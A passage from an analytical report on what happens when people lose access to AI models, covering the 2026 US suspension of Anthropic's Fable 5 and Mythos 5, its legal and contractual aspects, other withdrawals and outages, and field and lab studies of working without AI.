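Suppose the office with £10,000 of AI work a day had been using Fable 5, and that Opus 4.8 could do 95% of the same work. By the loss formula, 19 days without Fable 5 would have cost the office £9,500. If the letter had covered every Claude model, and the office had no other provider and could do only 20% of the work by hand, the same 19 days would have cost £152,000. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the loss depended on the government's choice to name only two models.

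Even an easy substitute takes some work to adopt. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note from a US law firm, singles out companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model, because their live products might have been relying on a model that was no longer available. It also advises companies to check whether internal policies, promises to customers, data-handling rules or sector regulations require a review of Opus 4.8 before they reroute work to it. Chatbot users only had to select another model from a menu, but a bank might have to validate the older model again for a task it had just moved to the newer one.

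The harms that have some documentation are small. In *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's support forum, one customer wrote that they had just bought a more expensive plan to use Fable 5 for a new project, and asked for a refund. Others had presumably bought upgrades directly from Anthropic for the same reason. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 and who cancelled by June 20. This report is second-hand but consistent with the complaints.

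Legion, a US start-up that makes software for trial lawyers and employs developers in Canada, made the largest claim of harm. It sued the government on June 23. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the filing, in which Legion called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that AI develops so fast that a company that falls behind while a model is unavailable can never catch up.

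There are reasons to doubt this. Legion had access to Fable 5 for about three days. Any rival that relied on Fable 5 lost it at the same moment, and Legion could also buy the models that its other rivals used. The lasting competitive damage should therefore be roughly the cost of switching, plus the loss of anything Legion had already built that only Fable 5 could run. That loss could be serious for a small firm that had just reorganised its work around the new model. But the passages quoted in the press contain no figures for lost sales or delayed releases, and a company asking a court for an urgent order has a strong incentive to describe its injury in the strongest terms.

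*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and investors to lose confidence. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would become an attractive backup for some uses, but that no country came close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington hesitate. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that nobody should have only one option. All of these remarks date from the first few days. Only the prediction about investors is easy to check. Bove put Anthropic's private valuation at roughly $1 trillion on July 1, compared with $965 billion in its May funding round. Private valuations are loose estimates, but this one gives no sign that investors lost confidence.

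### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for something. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and none had previously covered all foreigners. Kessler confirmed in his testimony that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to.

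Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations allow it to require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could plausibly interest such services, but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict users in every country.

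The harder legal question is whether anything was exported. When someone in Lyon sends Claude a question, the weights stay on a server and the user receives only the answer. The export-control bureau had long treated this as a service that its rules do not cover. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that the bureau did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to settle doubt about existing law.

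One of the two main arguments on the government's side is Rozenshtein's suggestion that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build such software might qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

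The essay also considers an argument from distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. If enough access amounts to obtaining the model, access might count as a release of the technology. The essay compares this with ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers source code but not finished programs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code. It would be odd to treat the laborious copying of an AI model more strictly.

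Export law fits the model weights much better, so it also fits the case of Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with them. An order covering only those employees would not have affected customers, but it would have kept some researchers away from the model whose safeguards the government wanted fixed.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who wrote after reading it were more doubtful, and their objections seem strong, particularly for users inside the United States. Legion argued similarly in its lawsuit, asking the court to cancel the order because it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Members of Congress also raised questions in a June 18 letter, calling the order a significant new application of export powers to AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export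 Controls*, 2026). The government lifted the controls one week after Legion sued. A strong legal argument is of limited use to a customer when the cutoff is likely to end before a court can decide the case.

Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. The president had set up that process by executive order ten days before the letter to Anthropic.

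### What customers were owed

Customers got no useful notice. Mishcon de Reya describes a withdrawal at a few hours' notice with no transition period. Anthropic received that notice, and most of its users found out when the models stopped working.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, require Anthropic to give business customers 30 days' notice if it ends the contract for its own convenience. If the law prohibits the service, Anthropic may suspend access immediately. It must make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the consequences. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or if serving that customer becomes materially more expensive. For other disputes, the terms limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude the cost of buying a substitute.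 A firm that pays £500 a month for a model and earns £50,000 a month with its help could therefore recover at most £6,000.

Large customers may negotiate something better, but Mishcon de Reya says that most agreements with AI providers contain broad rights to suspend service for regulatory reasons. Terms.Law's *The AI Vendor Shutdown Problem*, a commentary by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov, explains why the usual protections don't cover this kind of event. A business contract often includes an uptime guarantee, which gives the customer credits when the service fails, but most such guarantees exclude downtime caused by a government order. It may also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control, but some of these clauses list wars and earthquakes and not regulatory action. The contract may therefore not clearly cover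 the event for either party.

Few contracts seem to address risks specific to AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely did. Publicly filed agreements are a small part of all contracts, and lawyers may have rewritten some of them since the Fable 5 order, which came a few weeks after the search ended.

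Individual subscribers could at least ask for a refund. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* says that buyers in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area may receive a refund within 14 days of purchase, reduced according to their usage. A UK buyer who subscribed on June 9 to try Fable 5 would have had until June 23, but someone who had subscribed in May would have been too late.

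Legion sued the government but not Anthropic, probably because Anthropic's standard terms would have left it little to claim from the company. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion's complaint asserts a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, but under the standard terms that right does not apply when the law forbids the service. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts, which is much weaker than the enforceable notice or right of appeal that might address Philip Pettit's worry about domination.

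### Three withdrawals with other causes

Providers also withdraw access without government involvement. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company called Belo with an email saying that it had broken the usage policy, but not which rule. *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that more than 60 accounts stopped working and that the only way to appeal was an online form. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained on X, and the company regained access after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

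Belo's cutoff was much shorter than the Fable 5 suspension, but it removed access to more. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, whereas Belo's staff lost every Claude model, their stored conversations and the connections they had set up to other software. A rival chatbot could have answered new questions that afternoon, but it would not have had those conversations or connections. Most of the account comes from Molina, who had a grievance, and nobody has published a measure of how much work stopped. The cutoff began on a Friday and lasted 15 hours, so the direct loss was probably no more than about one working day.

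It is also unclear why Belo regained access. Anthropic may have found the mistake through its normal process, or Molina's post may have prompted someone to review the case. Other users replied that they had been submitting the same form for months without success. If publicity led to the review, a customer's chance of regaining access depends partly on how many people read its complaints.

In the second case, the users' own employer withdrew access. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Kahn reports that the Pentagon wanted the right to use AI for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it on government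 contracts. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's directive could not be enforced and found that the measures looked like punishment. A divided appeals panel has since held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

An analyst at a federal agency who used Claude every day had no say in this dispute, and it made no practical difference to them whether the provider or the buyer was at fault. The dispute also affected how people interpreted the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as a vindication of the Pentagon's decision to expel the company. But the ban had exceptions by the end of June, because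 Lutnick had cleared a group of organisations, including federal agencies, to use Mythos 5.

A provider can also take a model away from people by changing its price. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, most subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance, but only until July 7. After that, they would have to buy usage credits on top of their subscription. Android Authority (2026) observed that most users would soon lose the model again and be left with Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 unless they paid more. Anthropic later extended this access to July 12. According to its help page, *Claude Fable 5 promotional access*, users on one common type of business plan still need paid credits to use the Fable models, and some customers received a one-time credit to soften the change.

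This is a borderline case of withdrawal, because anyone willing to pay kept access to the model. For a student on a fixed budget, the effect was much like that of the June suspension, except that Anthropic announced this change a week ahead and it had no end date. It also resembles the introductory offers that economists expect in markets where customers find it hard to leave. But Fable 5 had been available so briefly that few subscribers can have been locked in to it.

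| Case | Who decided | Notice to users | Duration | Substitutes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cutoff to everyone | None | 19 days for most users of Fable 5; 14 for approved US users of Mythos 5 | Older Claude models on the same account; rival models | Reported partial refunds for recent upgrades; Legion's suit against the government |
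| Belo, April 2026 | Anthropic, apparently through an automated system | None | 15 hours | Rival models, without the stored work | Online form; public complaint |
| US federal agencies, from February 2026 | The president and the Pentagon, as the users' employer | Little for individual staff, after a public contract dispute | Months, with some exceptions by June | Other companies' models | Lawsuits by Anthropic; none for individual staff |
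| Fable 5 in subscriptions, July 2026 | Anthropic, through its prices | About a week, then a short extension | No end date | Cheaper Claude models, or Fable 5 for extra money | One-time credit for some customers |

Users got the most notice of the price change, the only withdrawal that Anthropic had time to plan. The two sudden cutoffs were made because someone suspected danger, which is a reason not to wait. Notice periods therefore seem likely to be shortest when customers most need them. A quick human review after a cutoff might partly solve this. In the Belo case, it would have taken Anthropic little effort and spared the customer most of the 15 hours without access.

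Governments can also restrict a model before its public release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it had done this at the government's request and called it a short-term step. Restricting a model before release is much easier on users than restricting it three days after. Companies left off OpenAI's list were at a disadvantage to those on it, but none of their products stopped working.

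### How often this happens, and what would have happened otherwise

Four cases cannot show how common withdrawal is. Belo's case is known because its chief executive complained on a public platform and news sites reported it. The users who say they waited months for an answer to the same form may include people whom Anthropic banned by mistake, people it banned rightly, or both. Estimating the risk to a business would require the number of business accounts that providers close each year, the share closed by mistake, and the time each customer took to regain access.

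Government orders could be even harder to count. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained the text. A letter that made a provider refuse a single foreign customer might never become public. A cutoff that affects hundreds of millions of people is very hard to hide, though, and Gartner knew of no earlier one, so large government withdrawals have probably been very rare so far. Small ones could be rare or fairly common.

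The cases also don't show what would have happened without the withdrawal. If Anthropic is right that other public models could do the same things, the suspension protected almost nobody, since an attacker could have used one of them. If the Commerce Department is right, the 19 days gave Anthropic time to fix a dangerous fault. Neither side can point to a prevented attack, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. The harms are hard to establish for the same reason. Legion's developers might have shipped a better product in June with Fable 5, or they might have spent those weeks learning to use it.

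These events also did not test whether people can still do the work themselves. Fable 5's users went back to a slightly weaker model, and federal staff could turn to other companies' models. Belo's employees came closest to working without AI, but only for a day, and nobody recorded what they produced.

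## Field studies of people working without AI they had come to use

There is little record of how people worked without AI after the withdrawals of 2026, but researchers have closely studied an earlier case in Italy. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected and processed personal data. According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from March 31 until April 28, when OpenAI met the authority's demands. Researchers could compare Italians with people in France, Austria and other nearby countries, who kept their access.

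### Three studies of Italian programmers

Many programmers work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change. Three studies of the ban apply a method called difference-in-differences to these records. Researchers estimate the ban's effect by measuring how much an outcome changed in the affected country and subtracting the change over the same period in similar, unaffected countries. This works provided that all the countries would have followed the same trend without the ban.

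Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban using data on over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release, a finished version of a program that others can download, fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. They found no significant effect over the next three working days. They suggested that people had lost time finding ways around the ban.

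The 50% drop was from a low base. About 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub didn't measurably change, and neither did any of the outcomes for users with no listed organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran eight tests on those first two days, and only the drop in releases was statistically significant. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

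The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It used data on more than 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on GitHub, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Experienced users produced about as much as before, though they seem to have closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks).

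Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, counting each person's new projects, code changes and proposals. This total fell by 6.4% in Italy while ChatGPT was banned there. Among the newest users it fell by 15.2%, and it had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users' output did not change significantly. Italians also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often, but the evidence for this is weaker.

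### Why the studies disagree

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after it |
| Measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work on a given day | How many projects, code changes and proposals a user made each week |
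| Inexperienced users | Accounts from 2017 or later, about half the sample | The newest quarter of accounts |

Bonabi and colleagues think a window of a few days is too short, because people design, write and test software over weeks. But their own weekly estimates show a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban, larger than in the second or third week. The two teams therefore found different results for much the same days.

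The difference in how the studies measure output probably explains more. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure is whether a programmer was active on a given day, so it would not show a drop from twenty code changes a day to ten. Bonabi and colleagues' measure would show it, and also gives more weight to very active people. This can't be the whole explanation either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions.

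The groups of beginners also differ in experience. Someone who joined GitHub in 2018 had about five years of practice by the time of the ban and may have gained from having to think a problem through, while someone in the newest quarter probably had much less practice and may have been stuck. That would reconcile the two results, but neither team tested it.

Many Italians could get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location but which many employers forbid. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. The teams disagree about which rival chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were available, but Bonabi and colleagues give specific European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, which seem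 more reliable.

Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether people had switched to Copilot. If they had, output should have fallen less in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported, but it fell by similar amounts in those projects and the others. Any workarounds would shrink a measured effect towards zero, not turn a loss into a gain, so they cannot explain why the teams disagree about beginners.

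The ban's effect on beginners is therefore still unclear. Its effect on programmers as a whole seems to have been somewhere between nothing and a modest loss.

### Analysts and traders

The ban also affected financial analysts, who study companies and forecast their profits. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped to write them. This makes it less likely that some other event in Italy that spring caused the changes, because it would have had to affect the same analysts most.

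Outages are another natural experiment. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that investors traded significantly fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) estimates that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% across eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar fall of 5.6% in trading by individual investors.

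These effects are surprisingly large for a product that was less than a year old during the eight outages. But someone who expects ChatGPT back in an hour can wait to trade, so the effects don't mean that investors had lost the ability to read a company report. A postponed or skipped trade also isn't necessarily a loss. Cheng told Lee that big financial institutions now usually have several AI tools, so an outage of one is unlikely to shut down the market.

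### Why 2023 is a poor guide to the present

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only four months before the Italian ban, so few people had had time to lose a skill. A student who began a course in September 2022 had spent the first part of it without ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 1 billion in August 2026.

People also use AI for larger pieces of work now. In 2023, programmers typically copied code from a chat window into their projects. Many now use agents, AI systems that write, run and test code with little supervision. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, cites an estimate that one such agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of code changes on GitHub. If all these tools disappeared now, output would probably fall much more than it did in Italy.

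The Italian studies probably understate how much people now depend on AI in general. But they may overstate how much people depend on any one company, because there are now more good substitutes if one is lost.

### Doing without AI by choice

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to stop using them for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a junior developer, a content creator, a DJ and a private English teacher. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, 200 entries in all, and then gave interviews of about an hour each.

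Some participants put tasks off until the study was over or abandoned them. One stopped polishing her English messages to her professor. Another found it tiring to think of search engine queries. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Participants also disliked asking other people for help because they expected to be a nuisance, although two participants found people more helpful than the models. Participants understood their work better when they had done all the reasoning themselves, and it felt more like their own.

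The study shows how people cope but not how much work they lose, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure the quantity or quality of what participants produced. Everyone also knew the models would be back in four days, so it was sensible to leave a tedious job until then. People who don't know when access will return can't plan like that.

All ten participants said that using language models had got in the way of learning or developing skills. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues more cautiously interpret the disruption as a sign that people had arranged their work around instant help, not as proof that their skills had declined. The difference matters because people can probably rearrange their work faster than they can relearn a skill.

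One undergraduate said that she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week. METR had the same problem recruiting experienced programmers. It paid them to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. In its first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR began a second study in August 2025, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

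Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks that METR had said to do without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have deterred some people. It thinks people declined mainly because they had come to expect more of AI, but it doesn't say how many declined. The second study still had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for programmers who had been in the first study and by 4% for new ones, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. It thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing tasks are the ones where people expected AI to help most.

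The programmers in METR's study who were unwilling to work without AI could probably still do so, since participants had a median of ten years' experience. But people keep up a skill by using it, and some of these programmers would not work without AI even for $50 an hour. Studies that rely on volunteers also tend to miss the people who would find it hardest to go without AI, so they may well underestimate the losses.

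### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Medical researchers have looked more directly at whether experts get worse at unaided work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after it was introduced.

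The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have caught.

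The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a trend over time could explain the result.

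Workload is another possible explanation, since busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. A comparison group of doctors who never received the AI would have helped to settle this.

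Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may have kept their skill but become less watchful because they were used to a machine pointing things out. The reason makes no difference to a patient examined on the first day without AI, but it affects how long the problem would last, since doctors can probably become watchful again sooner than they can relearn a skill.

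*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial in Norway in which AI was actually withdrawn. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

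| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of those seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study provides little evidence about them individually.

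The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more dangerous, did not change. Doctors who had grown used to AI may therefore have missed more small growths while still finding the important ones. The Norwegian study was prospective (planned before the data were collected) and followed the doctors for longer, so it is the better guide to what happens when doctors lose AI, at least for larger polyps.

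Neither study shows what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on quality measures. This is evidence against never-skilling, but the study covered only six endoscopists.

### How often the services fail

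Hosted models fail often enough for regular users to notice, but usually for hours, not days. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available for 99.64% of the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its Claude app. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (2026) converts these figures to about 8 and 13 hours of lost service. For the hypothetical worker whose output falls from 150 units a day to 80 without AI, 0.6% downtime would lower average output by less than half a unit a day. The companies calculate these figures themselves and average them over many features and types of customer, so some people will have lost more.

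| Date | Service | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2025 | Amazon's cloud | More than 315,000 problem reports in the US |
| October 29, 2025 | Microsoft's cloud | Nearly 96,000 reports in the US |
| November 2025 | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A failure that also disrupted ChatGPT |
| December 2, 2025 | ChatGPT | About 68,000 reports in the US |
| June 2, 2026 | Claude | Errors worldwide in the models, the API and the coding tool |
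| September 3, 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | All three failed at once for 93 minutes |
| November 25, 2026 | ChatGPT | Raised error rates for 4 hours 24 minutes, by IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) |

The reports in the table come from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Its owner, Ookla, counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

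Reports of problems rise with the number of users, so these figures don't show that AI services became eight times less reliable. If one user in a thousand reports a problem on an ordinary day, a service that grows from 100,000 users to 2 million will go from 100 reports a day to 2,000, even though it works just as well as before. If its median still reflects the early days, every ordinary day now counts as a disruption. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and then grew quickly, so growth must account for some of its 39 days of disruption, but not all, since it also had several serious outages in 2026. ChatGPT's median daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, which suggests that it became more reliable, unless people had stopped bothering to report problems.

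Report counts can be misleading. On September 3, 2026, Claude's main incident lasted nearly three hours and ChatGPT's about two, yet by Notebookcheck's figures, Claude's reports peaked at roughly 1,400 and ChatGPT's at more than 35,000.

The outages that day also matter to anyone who plans to switch providers when one fails. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, worked out the 93-minute overlap from the companies' own records. Based on their uptime figures, ChatGPT and Claude would both be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days if they failed independently. A single day is weak evidence of a shared weakness, and services may tend to fail at the same busy hours anyway. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis. No company has linked the incidents. Google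 reported no outage of Gemini, although some of its users had problems, so a second subscription would have helped only some people.

None of these studies measured how the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 affected people's work. The method researchers used in Italy would be hard to apply, because Anthropic switched the model off in every country at once. Researchers could instead compare programmers who had adopted Fable 5 with those who had stayed on an older model, but people who adopt a model within three days of its release are hardly typical. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, describes stalled work and jokes about engineers having to "actually write code" again in its account of the Claude outage ten days before the suspension, but gives no measurements.

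## Experiments that take the AI away

Most people in the field studies had chosen to use AI, or worked somewhere that had chosen it for them, so they may have differed from non-users to begin with. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who gets an assistant, then take it away and give everyone the same test.

### Three experiments with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half the participants had a chat assistant beside the problem. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had the solution, so these participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. According to the instructions, the assistant would be missing for some unspecified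 problems. It disappeared without warning before the last three, which everyone did alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used questions about pairs of short texts. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table gives the average share of the last three problems that people solved or skipped.

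| Experiment | People counted | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could reach 3 by copying the AI's answers. Including people who failed an attention check, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost its weakest members, while the AI group kept most of its own. If the dropped participants would have solved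 30% of the final problems, putting them back would shrink the gap from 17 points to about 6.

In the repeat experiment, everyone did three easy fraction problems before anybody had AI, and Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved none of them. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant, so both groups had something taken away. The gap between the groups was now 6 points, which is still statistically significant and the best estimate for fractions. In the reading experiment, which also tested people beforehand, the gap was 13 points.

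Liu and colleagues also conclude that AI makes people give up more easily, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the repeat experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.24). The claim is therefore based mostly on the first experiment, whose groups were not comparable, and on the reading experiment, where an answer given in under five seconds also counted as a skip.

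Liu and colleagues suspect that the harm falls mainly on people who ask for answers. In the repeat, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 0.65 of the final problems, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 0.76. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't show causation, as the researchers acknowledge. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 0.89, far more than the control group's 0.77. The assistant can hardly have caused that difference, so these participants were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The early test found no significant difference between the three groups, but its three easy problems may not have been enough to detect one.

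### Less learning, less effort and lost skill

A person who does worse after losing an assistant may have learned less while using it, may be making less effort, or may have lost a skill.

Reduced effort could explain up to about half of the gap in both fractions experiments, because skipped problems counted as wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might stop trying because an assistant that answers in seconds makes working by hand feel slow, and because people who never work alone don't find out what they can do.

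Less learning probably explains much of the rest. The control group had just done 11 or 12 problems by hand, including one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Everyone had seen that problem, but only the control group had to work it out.

Lost skill is the least likely explanation, since adults who learned to add fractions at school are unlikely to forget how in ten minutes. In the repeat, people who had used the AI for answers scored 11 points lower at the end than in the early test, but two of the three final problems took more steps than the early ones. The control group's score stayed level, probably because practice made up for the extra difficulty, and the AI users had missed that practice.

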